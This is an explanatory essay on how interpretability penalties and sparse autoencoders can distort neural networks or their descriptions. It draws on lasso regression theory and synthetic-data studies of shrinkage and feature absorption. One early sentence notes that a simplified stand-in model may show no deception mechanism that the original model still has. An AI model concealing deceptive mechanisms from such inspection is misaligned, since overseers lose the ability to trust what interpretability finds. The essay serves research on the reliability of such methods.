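# Do training penalties meant to make neural networks interpretable change what the networks compute?

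## What the penalties do, and three ways they could mislead

A neural network computes its output through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large language model has billions, until the outputs score well on a task. Ordinary training does not reward a network for being easy to understand, and most of the resulting networks are hard to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from the weights and activations what procedure a network has learned.

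Some researchers change the training to make networks easier to interpret. They add a penalty, a term that increases the training loss when the network has some property, such as many neurons active at once. Or they impose a hard constraint, such as keeping only the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. The resulting network has fewer active parts or connections, and people can often say what the remaining parts do. But the penalty helped produce the structure they are interpreting. A penalised network may use a neat algorithm only because a messier one would have raised the loss too much. Ordinary networks can mislead too, because a description of one may be neat only because of the method used to produce it.

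*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of why this matters. Researchers might search a simplified stand-in for a language model and find no mechanism for deception. But the original model may compute the same outputs differently, so the search doesn't rule out such a mechanism there.

### The objective, and what it makes costly

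Nearly all of these methods fit one formula:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · P(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L_task measures error on the task, P is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. With λ above zero, training can increase the task error somewhat if doing so reduces the weighted penalty λP by more. Many settings of the weights may also solve a task about equally well, and among those the formula favours the one with the lowest P, even when λ is small. So an unchanged task error is weak evidence that the computation is unchanged.

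The most familiar penalties apply to activations. Researchers usually want to limit the L0, the count of nonzero values. But Barez and colleagues explain that this count stays the same when a value moves a little, so training by small steps gets no signal for how to reduce it. Researchers usually penalize the L1 instead, the sum of absolute values, which falls steadily as any value moves toward zero. Penalties and constraints on weights limit the connections between neurons. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step.

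Penalties can also target attention connections. Most language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention carries information from one position in the text to another. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put a gate on every possible connection between two positions. Each gate opens with a probability that the model learns, and the penalty is the expected number of open gates. They minimise this number subject to the task loss staying below a ceiling close to the original model's loss. In the formula above, λ rises while the loss is under the ceiling and falls when the loss goes over it.

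The last family penalizes unsaturated units. A unit is saturated when a small change in its input does not change its output. In *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, Goroshin and LeCun (2013) penalize each unit by the distance between its input and the nearest flat stretch of its activation function. If the function is flat at both ends, the penalty is zero only when the unit is fully off or fully on, which pushes units towards a binary code. The common ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, has only one flat stretch. The distance to it equals the activation, so for ReLU units the saturation penalty is the same as an L1 penalty.

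### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French or a bracket still being open. *Zoom In*, an essay in the online journal Distill, proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a point in d-dimensional space, and a feature is strong when that point lies far along the feature's direction. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it.

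Some features line up with a single neuron, which makes that neuron easy to label, but many do not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the name superposition to storing more features than there are dimensions, so that features share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. The three directions can be set 120 degrees apart. Red alone then reads 1 along its own direction and −½ along each of the others, and a threshold at zero removes the false readings. But when all three colours are present at full strength, the directions cancel and the activations are the same as for no colour at all, so superposition is useful only if features are seldom active together.

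Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, built a method on that rarity. If only a few features are active on any input, it may be possible to recover them by looking for a set of directions from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild every activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that does the looking. It takes x, the activations of a finished language model at one place, and computes

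c = ReLU(Mx + b)  and  x̂ = Mᵀc

Each entry of c is a latent. Each row of M is the direction that one latent writes, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions scaled by their latents. There are usually more latents than entries in x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the L1 penalty. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of each row of M. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the rows to compensate, without setting any latents to zero.

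The choice of λ matters because too little sparsity leaves several features mixed in one latent, and too much makes the autoencoder discard information (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The penalty also biases the nonzero values. If an activation vector is exactly a times one latent's direction, and the latent's value is c, the loss is (a − c)² + λc. This is smallest at c = a − λ/2 if a exceeds λ/2, and at c = 0 otherwise. Weak features therefore vanish, and the values of strong ones are too small by λ/2, an effect called shrinkage. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest latents avoid shrinkage, but k must be fixed in advance.

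All of this depends on superposition being real. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that methods of this kind can yield interpretable features even without it. Finding interpretable features is therefore poor evidence that a model uses superposition.

Features describe what a network represents at one point. A circuit is a small set of components and connections proposed to carry out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. Researchers test the proposal by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measuring how the output changes. The circuit is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Both tests provide evidence about faithfulness, the degree to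 which a description matches what the network it describes does. The tests are imperfect, as Gao and colleagues say of their own version, which uses averages, and the results apply only to the network tested.

### On the network, or on its description

What a penalty can damage depends on which network's weights it adjusts. A penalty on a network's own activations, weights or attention connections changes the weights that perform the task, so the trained network depends on the penalty's strength, λ, and its algorithm may too.

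A sparse autoencoder's penalty cannot do this. The language model is complete before the autoencoder's training begins, and its weights stay fixed throughout. It gives the same answers whether the autoencoder is good, bad or absent. Raising λ changes M and b, and the worst outcome is a wrong account of an unaltered network. (Goroshin and LeCun also work with autoencoders, but theirs are the networks under study, so their penalty belongs with those that can change the computation.)

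Some methods both interpret a trained model and change it. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model around a sparse autoencoder, so that the model's activations become sparse combinations of the autoencoder's directions. The pressure for sparsity then acts on the model's own weights and can therefore change what the model computes.

Gao and colleagues prefer to constrain the network itself. They argue that circuits built from a describing model's units "may reflect the chosen abstractions" as well as the real mechanism. This concern is fair, and their method brings the description closer to the network it describes, but that constrained network differs from the ordinary networks people use.

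### Three distortions

Changed computation means that the penalised network works differently from its unpenalised counterpart. For example, an unpenalised network might classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable by adding up slight evidence from forty words. A second network, trained with a penalty on attention connections, might use the two strongest adjectives and classify just as many reviews correctly. A researcher could understand the second network perfectly and still be wrong about how the first one works.

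Misdescription is a mismatch between a description and the network it came from. Suppose a trained image network has one direction for "red" and another, at right angles to it, for "fruit", and most of the red things in its data are strawberries. On a strawberry, both features have strength 1. If an autoencoder uses two latents, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same vector with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a "red fruit" latent, even though the network stores the two properties separately and may also use them separately.

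Selection is unstable when equally good fits pick different features or components. Suppose two neurons carry almost the same signal about whether a text is in French, and the task needs only one of them. A penalty on components discourages keeping both, and the random starting weights determine which one remains. It might be neuron 12 in one run and neuron 80 in the next. The lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, can choose between correlated variables in much the same way. Each result may be accurate about the neuron that remains, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the other neuron carried no signal about French.

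None of these distortions implies another. In the film example, the description is faithful to the sparse network but gives no information about the dense one, which was trained without sparsity pressure. In the strawberry example, the network is unchanged but the description is wrong. That description may also be stable, since every refit uses the same penalties and can arrive at the same "red fruit" latent. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is correct. Similarly, a circuit that passes every ablation test in a sparse model has been tested only in that model.

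Whether changed computation is a fault depends on what the penalised network is for. Draye and colleagues say they do not aim to preserve the dense model's circuit, and they expect sparse training to reorganise the computation. That is not a problem for someone who means to use the sparse model itself. Gao and colleagues also want to learn about dense models from their sparse ones, and they treat the resemblance between the two as still to be established. Measuring change also requires a baseline, because two dense networks that differ only in their random starting weights may already differ internally. Only differences beyond that should be attributed to the penalty.

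### What each kind of evidence can detect

Regression theory is the clearest setting because the true variables have an exact definition and one can prove under which conditions an L1 penalty selects the wrong ones. It can show that the penalty itself causes wrong or unstable selection, even without anything specific to neural networks, but not that any particular network meets the conditions.

Tests on synthetic data come closer to the practical problem. The researcher chooses the features, mixes them into artificial activations, fits an autoencoder and compares its latents with those features. This detects misdescription directly, including the stable kind. How well the result applies to real networks depends on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones, which is hard to judge when nobody knows the real features.

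Repeated fitting doesn't require a known answer and works on real networks. Researchers refit with new random starts or on different subsamples and count the results that recur. This exposes unstable selection but would miss the "red fruit" latent.

Control experiments can reveal some errors that repeating an experiment does not. Researchers can vary the penalty and check whether a finding still holds. They can also remove the learned computation, for example by replacing the trained weights with random ones, and check whether the method still returns readable features. If it does, readability alone cannot show that the method has found something the network learned. This control does not show which features from the trained network are real.

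Only a comparison of penalised and unpenalised networks gives direct evidence of whether the penalties change what networks compute. Equal task scores do not settle the question, for the reason given above, so the comparison has to include the features and circuits inside the networks. That requires a description of the dense, unpenalised network, which is the harder one to interpret. If the description comes from a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, an apparent difference between the networks may be an error in describing one of them.

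## Theory from regression: when an L1 penalty picks the wrong variables

Linear regression predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of variables, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and a theorist can decide in advance which variables really make up y. The lasso then chooses the coefficients that minimise

½ · (average squared error) + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

The lasso selects a variable when it gives that variable a nonzero coefficient. People use the lasso to predict y and also to learn which variables matter. It can predict y well but fail to identify those variables.

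### Shrinkage in one dimension

Suppose the only data point is the number 2, and the task is to choose the x that minimises ½(2 − x)² + λ|x|. When x is positive, raising it slightly lowers the squared term at the rate 2 − x and raises the penalty at the rate λ. The two rates balance at x = 2 − λ. At λ = 0.5 the estimate is therefore 1.5, and at λ = 2 or more it is zero. (The sparse autoencoder loss above has no ½ in front of the error, which is why its shrinkage is λ/2.)

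On the same problem, a squared penalty, ½λx², gives x = 2/(1 + λ), which is also too small but never reaches zero. An L0 penalty, which adds λ for any nonzero value, gives exactly 2 as long as λ is below 2, and zero above that. It does not shrink x, because the penalty is the same at 1.5 as at 2.

When several variables are correlated, shrinkage can change which ones the lasso selects, because the shrunken coefficients leave part of y unexplained and another variable can help fit that part. With a single variable, shrinkage does not affect selection.

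### Three variables, one of them irrelevant

Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ exactly, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated. A third variable, x₃, does not affect y but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. All three variables have variance 1, and the data are unlimited, so the covariances are exact. Ordinary regression without a penalty then returns the correct coefficients, (1, 1, 0).

The residual is the part of y that the current coefficients fail to explain. A small increase in a coefficient lowers the error term at a rate equal to that variable's covariance with the residual, and raises the penalty at the rate λ. So at the lasso's minimum, every selected variable has a covariance of exactly λ with the residual (or −λ, if its coefficient is negative), and every unselected variable has a covariance between −λ and λ.

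When λ is large enough, all the coefficients are zero and the residual is y itself. x₁ and x₂ each have a covariance of 1 with y, but x₃ has a covariance of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. As λ falls, x₃ therefore enters first, at λ = 1.2, with the coefficient 1.2 − λ. The covariance of x₁ with the residual is then 1 − 0.6(1.2 − λ), or 0.28 + 0.6λ, which stays below λ until λ drops to 0.7. For λ between 0.7 and 1.2, the lasso selects the irrelevant variable and neither of the true ones.

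When λ is below 0.7, all three variables have nonzero coefficients. Setting each variable's covariance with the residual equal to λ gives the coefficients (1 − 1.43λ, 1 − 1.43λ, 0.71λ). The third is positive whenever λ is positive, so x₃ stays in the model however small the penalty is.

| λ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Share of the variance of y explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 40% |
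| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 99% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

At λ = 0.1, the fit explains 99% of the variance but includes a variable that plays no part in generating y. A researcher who judged the model by its predictions would have no reason to suspect that variable.

Some of this would happen under any pressure for sparsity. If the penalty is λ times the number of nonzero coefficients (an L0 penalty), x₃ alone is the best choice for λ between 0.28 and 0.72, because it stands in for two variables but incurs the penalty only once. The "red fruit" latent in the strawberry example arises in the same way. Below 0.28, the L0 penalty gives exactly (1, 1, 0), which the L1 penalty never does at any positive λ because it shrinks the coefficients.

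### The irrepresentable condition

Suppose the lasso selected exactly x₁ and x₂. Each would then have a covariance of λ with the residual. Since x₃ equals 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus an unrelated part, its covariance with the residual would be 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. This is more than λ, so a solution without x₃ cannot be the minimum. Reducing λ doesn't help, because 1.2λ is greater than λ for every positive λ.

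The same argument works for any number of variables. Regress an irrelevant variable on all the relevant ones, give each resulting coefficient the sign that the relevant variable has in the true model, and add them up. If the total is between −1 and 1, the lasso can leave the irrelevant variable out. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named this the irrepresentable condition, since it requires that the relevant variables cannot represent an irrelevant one too fully. In matrix form it is

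|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where C₁₁ holds the covariances among the relevant variables, C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant variables, and β₁ the true coefficients of the relevant ones. The inequality has to hold for every irrelevant variable separately.

The condition depends on the signs of the true coefficients but not on their sizes, so stronger effects do not help to meet it. If y were x₁ − x₂, the total for x₃ would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso could leave x₃ out. Zhao and Yu ran a simulation of this kind with 1,000 samples, some noise, and an irrelevant variable built as two thirds of x₁ plus two thirds of x₂ plus a random part. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it, but with −2 and 3, a suitable λ removed it.

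Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed set of variables, this condition almost exactly determines whether the lasso succeeds. If the total stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the probability that the lasso finds the right variables with the right signs approaches 1 as the data grow. If the total reaches 1 or more, that probability does not approach 1 however much the data grow, even with the best λ chosen in hindsight.

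It is harder to say how often real data meet the condition. Keeping every correlation below 1/(2q − 1) is sufficient, where q is the number of relevant variables, but with ten relevant variables that limit is only about 0.05. Zhao and Yu also drew random covariance matrices and counted how many met the condition. When half the variables were relevant, about a third of the matrices met it with 8 variables, 1.3% with 32, and none out of 1,000 with 64. The shares were higher when only one variable in eight was relevant, at 83% with 32 variables and 19.5% with 256. Random matrices are a rough substitute for real data, and some regular patterns of correlation always meet the condition, such as one in which correlation decays steadily with the distance between variables. Still, the condition seems hard to meet when many variables are relevant.

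Zhao and Yu argue that the lasso picks the wrong variables because it shrinks the true coefficients too heavily and then compensates with correlated irrelevant variables. They suggest penalising large coefficients less, so that the penalty behaves more like an L0 penalty. But the minimisation problem is then no longer convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

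### False discoveries among independent variables

*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that the lasso can pick the wrong variables even when the variables are independent and their effects are strong.

They assume that every entry in the data table is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The number of samples n and the number of variables p both grow, with a fixed ratio between them. The share of variables with nonzero true coefficients is also fixed, an assumption called linear sparsity. The noise can have any fixed size, including zero. A false discovery is a selected variable whose true coefficient is zero. Since the variables are independent, such a variable can't be a reasonable proxy for another one.

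Su and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the more of the true variables the lasso finds, the higher the minimum share of false discoveries among the variables it selects. They give an explicit formula for this minimum. With probability approaching 1, no λ brings the share noticeably below it, even if the analyst looks at the data before choosing λ and even if there is no noise. The formula gives the best case across all possible true coefficients, so the share can be higher for any particular set. In some settings the lasso cannot find all the true variables. When n is 30% of p and 15% of the variables matter, it finds at most about 68% of those that matter.

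One of their simulations has 1,010 samples and 1,000 variables, 200 of which have a true coefficient of 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The problem is easy, since ranking the variables by their ordinary least-squares coefficients puts the 200 true ones on top practically every time. Over 100 repetitions, the lasso selected on average only about 32 true variables before its first false one. By the time it had selected all 200, an average of 15% of its selections were false.

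Shrinkage is again the cause, but here it acts through chance correlations. When the lasso shrinks a true coefficient, part of that variable's effect stays in the residual. An irrelevant variable has a small chance correlation with each leftover part, typically about 1/√n. With k true variables selected, these k contributions, some positive and some negative, add up to a typical size of about λ√(k/n). If k is a tiny fraction of n, this sum is far below λ, too small to bring irrelevant variables into the model. But if k is a fixed share of n, the typical sum is a fixed share of λ, so for some irrelevant variables it will exceed λ by chance, and they will enter the model.

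A rough calculation matches the simulation surprisingly well. With 200 true variables and 1,010 samples, the typical size is about half of λ, after allowing for chance correlations among the true variables. A normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations from zero between 4% and 5% of the time. With 800 irrelevant variables, that gives about 35 false discoveries, or 15% of the 235 variables selected. Su and colleagues present their own version of this argument as a heuristic and prove the trade-off another way.

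They also prove that an L0 penalty avoids the trade-off in this setting. If the true coefficients are all equal and strong enough, and there are fewer true variables than samples, some λ gives almost no false discoveries and almost no misses. But finding the L0 solution may take a search that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

These results are consistent with Zhao and Yu. Independent variables easily satisfy the irrepresentable condition, and their accidental correlations disappear as the data grow if the set of variables stays fixed. Su and colleagues let the number of true variables grow with the data, so the correlations persist. Which regime describes a given problem is partly a matter of judgement. In another of their simulations, with 250 samples and only 18 true variables out of 1,000, false discoveries still averaged 13.4% when the lasso had found every true variable.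 Without noise the figure fell to 1.7%, so noise caused most of the errors in that sparser case.

### Sparsity and stability

A method that selects well on average can also be erratic. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that sparse algorithms, including the lasso, cannot have a certain kind of stability. This stability is defined in terms of a method's predictions, though people sometimes take the result to be about which variables the method picks.

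A learning algorithm has a uniform stability bound β if deleting one of its m training samples and retraining changes the loss on any test point by at most β, whatever the training set and the deleted sample. The bound is useful if it falls towards zero as m grows. It falls in proportion to 1/m for ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, but does not fall for the lasso.

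A small example shows why. Suppose y = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in every sample but the last, where x₁ = 0, x₂ = 10 and y = 0. Trained on all the samples, the lasso puts all the weight on x₁, since any weight on x₂ would add error on the last sample. Without that sample, the two variables are identical and the L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them, so putting all of it on x₂ is an equally good minimum. If the algorithm returns that solution and λ is small, its prediction for the deleted sample jumps from 0 to nearly 10. This can happen even with a million other samples. Ridge regression divides the weight evenly between copies, because an even split minimizes the sum of squared weights. When its penalty grows in proportion to the number of samples, deleting one sample in a million barely changes that split.

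The theorem describes a worst case that requires both exact copies and an unlucky choice between tied solutions, so it gives little idea of how the lasso behaves on ordinary data. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* gives sufficient conditions for the lasso's result to stay the same when the data change slightly.

A penalty can also give both sparsity and stability. Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, show that strongly convex penalties, roughly those that curve upwards everywhere, give uniform stability. The L1 penalty has straight sides, so it is not strongly convex. Adding a small squared term makes it so, and the resulting penalty, known as the elastic net, still sets many coefficients to exactly zero. But it no longer keeps one of two identical variables and drops the other.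 So stability seems to conflict more with removing duplicates than with setting coefficients to zero. This does little for interpretability, because removing duplicates is a large part of what makes a sparse description short.

Unstable predictions and unstable selection can occur separately. A refit can keep the same variables but change their coefficients enough to alter the predictions. And if two variables are near copies in both the training and test data, the lasso can swap one for the other with almost no effect on its predictions.

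### Good predictions from different variables

In an example of such swapping from economics, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) fitted the lasso to separate parts of one housing dataset. The fits predicted about equally well but used different variables.

The data cover 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, with 150 variables for predicting the logarithm of a home's value. Mullainathan and Spiess first fitted the lasso to a random tenth of the data and chose the λ that best predicted the values of held-out homes. Then they divided all the homes at random into ten parts of about 5,000 each, fitted the lasso to each part with that same λ, and plotted which coefficients were not zero. Because they did not tune λ again for each part, the differences between parts come only from which homes fell in which part.

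The lasso predicted reasonably well on these data. In a related exercise, trained on 10,000 homes and tested on the rest, it explained 43.3% of the variance in log value, compared with 41.7% for ordinary regression. Such figures don't show that the list of selected variables changed from one part of the data to the next.

The likely explanation is that many housing variables carry overlapping information. A home with more rooms usually has more floor area, so either variable can largely replace the other, and small chance differences in the sample decide which one gets the coefficient. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) calls such variables substitutes. If x₁ and x₂ are substitutes, and so are x₃ and x₄, choosing one variable from each pair gives four equally good models, and it recommends reporting all of them along with the possible swaps.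 Stability selection, which counts how often each variable recurs across refits, can make both members of a pair look unreliable even when one or the other is needed every time.

No one knows the true model of house prices, so we can't tell from the ten fits which selection was right, or whether "right" has a clear meaning when variables overlap this much. But the fits do show that no single one of them can be read as a list of what determines a home's value.

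The gap between prediction and selection also affects the choice of λ. Analysts usually choose the λ that predicts best, as Mullainathan and Spiess did. Zhao and Yu cite earlier work showing that the λ that estimates the coefficients best does not reliably select the right variables, even when the variables are uncorrelated. Good estimation requires little shrinkage, and so a small λ, but a small λ lets irrelevant variables in.

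### From regression to neural networks

Part of this theory applies to sparse autoencoders almost word for word. Hold an autoencoder's directions fixed and look for the latents that best rebuild one activation vector under an L1 penalty. This is a lasso problem. The activation vector takes the place of y, the directions are the variables and the latents are their coefficients. The number of entries in the vector takes the place of the number of samples, and the cosine of the angle between two directions takes the place of a correlation. (An actual autoencoder only approximates the minimum, since it computes its latents in a single step, and it does not allow negative ones.)

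The three-variable example also applies to autoencoders. Suppose an autoencoder has directions for "red" and "fruit", at right angles, and a third direction whose cosine with each is 0.6. On an input such as a strawberry, where both features have strength 1, the L1 solution activates the third latent whenever λ is small enough for any latent to activate. The argument of Su and colleagues has a counterpart too. They cite a result that, for random designs, the lasso needs roughly 2k log p samples to recover k strong variables out of p without error. With the 1,000 entries of an activation vector as the samples and 16,000 latents as the variables, the limit would be about 50 active features. This is only a rough guide, because the directions in a trained autoencoder are not random.

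An autoencoder also learns its directions under the same penalty that selects among them, which is probably the largest difference from regression. In regression, x₃ can do harm only if it is already in the data. Training an autoencoder can create an x₃ whenever one would lower the loss, or discard one that seldom helps. The irrepresentable condition assumes the variables are fixed, so it cannot predict which will happen.

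The lasso's loss is convex, so any competent algorithm reaches a minimum from any starting point, and theorems about the minimum apply to the result the analyst gets. The loss of a neural network or an autoencoder is not convex, so where training ends depends on the random starting weights. This adds a source of unstable selection that the regression results don't cover. Non-convexity also weakens the case for replacing the L1 penalty with something closer to the L0, because the theorem in favour of the L0 assumes that one can find the best solution, and with a non-convex loss there is usually no way to check whether one has.

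Calculating any of the error rates above also requires knowing the true coefficients. Nobody has the equivalent for a language model, and it isn't obvious that a unique list of its features exists, so "false discovery" has no agreed meaning there.

The lasso leaves y unchanged, so the theory covers wrong descriptions and unstable selection of variables, but not changes in what a network computes. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ were signals inside a network, and a penalty during training led the output to depend on x₃, x₃ would no longer be irrelevant, and a description that included it would be correct.

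## Synthetic data with known features: what sparse autoencoders get wrong

In tests on synthetic data, the researcher chooses the true features, how often and how strongly each one is active, and which ones tend to occur together. Each artificial activation vector is the sum of its active features. Researchers usually compare an autoencoder's latents with the true features by the cosine between their directions, which is 1 for a perfect match.

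The interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* found in an early test that a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the features that had generated the data. Later experiments, which made features co-occur in more awkward ways or gave the autoencoder too few latents, found several kinds of error.

Synthetic data can be built to satisfy everything the method assumes, with features that are directions and only a few active at once. If an autoencoder still gets the features wrong, the cause must be its training objective or the limits on its size and design. These experiments can therefore show that a penalty alone is enough to cause an error, but not how often the error occurs in real networks, because that depends on how those networks' features co-occur.

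A high cosine does not quite prove success either. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained autoencoder, every feature had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.9, ignoring sign, but two of those latents never became active when their feature was present. In a degraded autoencoder, this happened with 17 of the 22. It happened partly because the network stored some features as opposite directions, so a latent for one also counted as a match for the other.

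### When one merged latent costs less than two

In the strawberry example, a single latent pointing halfway between "red" and "fruit" lowers the L1 from 2 to 1.41 and the L0 from 2 to 1. Merging therefore reduces an L1 penalty by 29% or an L0 penalty by half, and the reconstruction is equally good.

The saving arises only on inputs that contain both features, so whether it justifies using a latent depends on how often such inputs occur and what else the latent could represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find True Features* (Till, 2024) describes a case with three latents and three features, A, B and C, where C is rare. The autoencoder can either give each feature its own latent, or ignore C and use the three latents for A, B, and A and B together.

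Under the loss from the first section, squared error plus λ times the L1, the second arrangement has a lower total loss when A and B occur together often enough relative to C. Suppose that the features are at right angles and have strength 1 when active, that C always occurs alone, and that λ is 0.1. An input containing A and B has a loss of 0.195 with separate latents and 0.139 with the merged one, so merging saves 0.056. An input containing C has a loss of 0.0975 if C has a latent and 1 if it doesn't, so losing that latent adds about 0.9. Replacing C's latent with the merged one therefore lowers the total loss once A and B occur together about 16 times as often as C occurs. With λ at 0.3, a little under 5 times is enough. If the autoencoder has a spare latent, using it for the merged one lowers the loss however rarely A and B occur together.

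This assumes that the encoder can turn off the separate latents when both features are present. A commenter on Till's essay gave weights that do so. If x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of A and B, the three latents can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). When both strengths are 1, only the last is active. These weights work because each strength is either 0 or 1. Till expected that an autoencoder might use more latents for different mixtures of A and B if the strengths varied.

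*Sparse autoencoders find composed features* tested the idea with two groups of two features, like colours and shapes. Each input contained one feature from each group, with random strengths. The autoencoders almost always learned the four pairs rather than the individual features. Adding a loss term that penalised similar directions did not help.

Commenters objected that nothing in these data identified the four chosen features as the true ones. Every feature always appeared with a partner, and the data varied most along the diagonals, the directions in which the latents pointed. One commenter called the result a success for the autoencoder, which seems right for those data. The objection is much weaker for a further version, in which three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature. More of the autoencoders found the true features in that version, but they still did not do so reliably.

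### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes each active latent too small by λ/2, as the one-latent calculation in the first section showed. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, looked for this effect by training an autoencoder on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. The reconstructed vectors were 0.84 to 0.89 times as long as the originals in the first five layers and 0.995 times as long in the last.

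They then continued training without the penalty, keeping the encoder fixed so that the same latents stayed active on the same inputs. Adjusting the latents' scale and directions cut the squared reconstruction error by 9% and removed 24% of the harm to the model's predictions from replacing its real activations with reconstructions. Shrinkage therefore explained some of the error, but most of it had other sources. The formula implies that a feature's frequency should not affect shrinkage, but latents that were active more often needed more correction.

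Synthetic data make it easier to isolate the penalty's effect. Bal kept the set of active latents fixed on each input and refitted only their values. The values rose by 22.5% in an L1 autoencoder but changed by 0.05% in a top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k largest latents and has no penalty.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) separated the encoder's two jobs. A gate determines which latents are active, and a second part estimates their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. To save parameters, both parts use the same directions and differ only in scale and offset. The result is equivalent to an encoder with a JumpReLU function, which outputs zero below a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders eliminated shrinkage and needed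 about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that rescaling the latents of an ordinary L1 autoencoder did not fully repair it, since the penalty can affect the directions it learns as well as the latents' values. The gated design reduces that problem but does not remove the incentive to merge latents, because the penalty on the gate is still lower for one merged latent than for two separate ones. In a top-k autoencoder, merging frees one of the k places for another latent.

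### Feature absorption

Merging is easiest when one feature never occurs without another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" implies a feature for "starts with S". An autoencoder could have a latent for each, with both active on "short". It can also add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keep the general latent off for that word. Then only one latent is active, the reconstruction is just as good, and no other feature loses its latent. With an L1 penalty, this lowers the loss for any λ above zero.

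Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and reproduced it with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an L1 autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed only the co-occurrence, so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 was present but kept its overall frequency of 5%. The latent for feature 0 still wrote the right direction but was no longer active when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 now wrote the sum of both directions. The other two latents remained correct.

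*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that absorption can also happen when the two features don't always occur together, depending on the strength of the penalty. The arithmetic above shows why. When the specific feature occurs alone, the merged latent leaves half of that feature's squared length as error. With λ at 0.1 and both strengths at 1, merging still lowers the total loss if the specific feature occurs with the general one more than about 8.4 times as often as without it. At λ = 0.3, the threshold falls to 2.7 times.

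Researchers can use first letters to look for absorption in a real model because the right answer is known for every word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. They then looked for the latents closest to each probe in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for that model. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S" and scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. But it was inactive on "short", a word the model can spell, and a latent specific to "short" was active instead.

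That latent's cosine with the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's tendency to answer S, but ablation had no significant effect once the probe's direction was removed from the latent. This is good evidence that the model used the "starts with S" direction on "short", and that the main latent's label was wrong for that word.

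Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and there was more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. The measure probably misses cases, since it counts absorption only when a single latent dominates and the general latents don't activate at all. Absorption appeared in both Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders and top-k autoencoders for another model, so these two designs don't prevent it, although they do prevent shrinkage.

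*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* considers a different fix, tying the encoder to the decoder so that each latent reads the same direction it writes. Absorption depends on these two directions being different, because the general latent writes "starts with S" but must read something like "starts with S and is not 'short'". Tying rules that out, but it does not prevent mixing in an autoencoder with too few latents.

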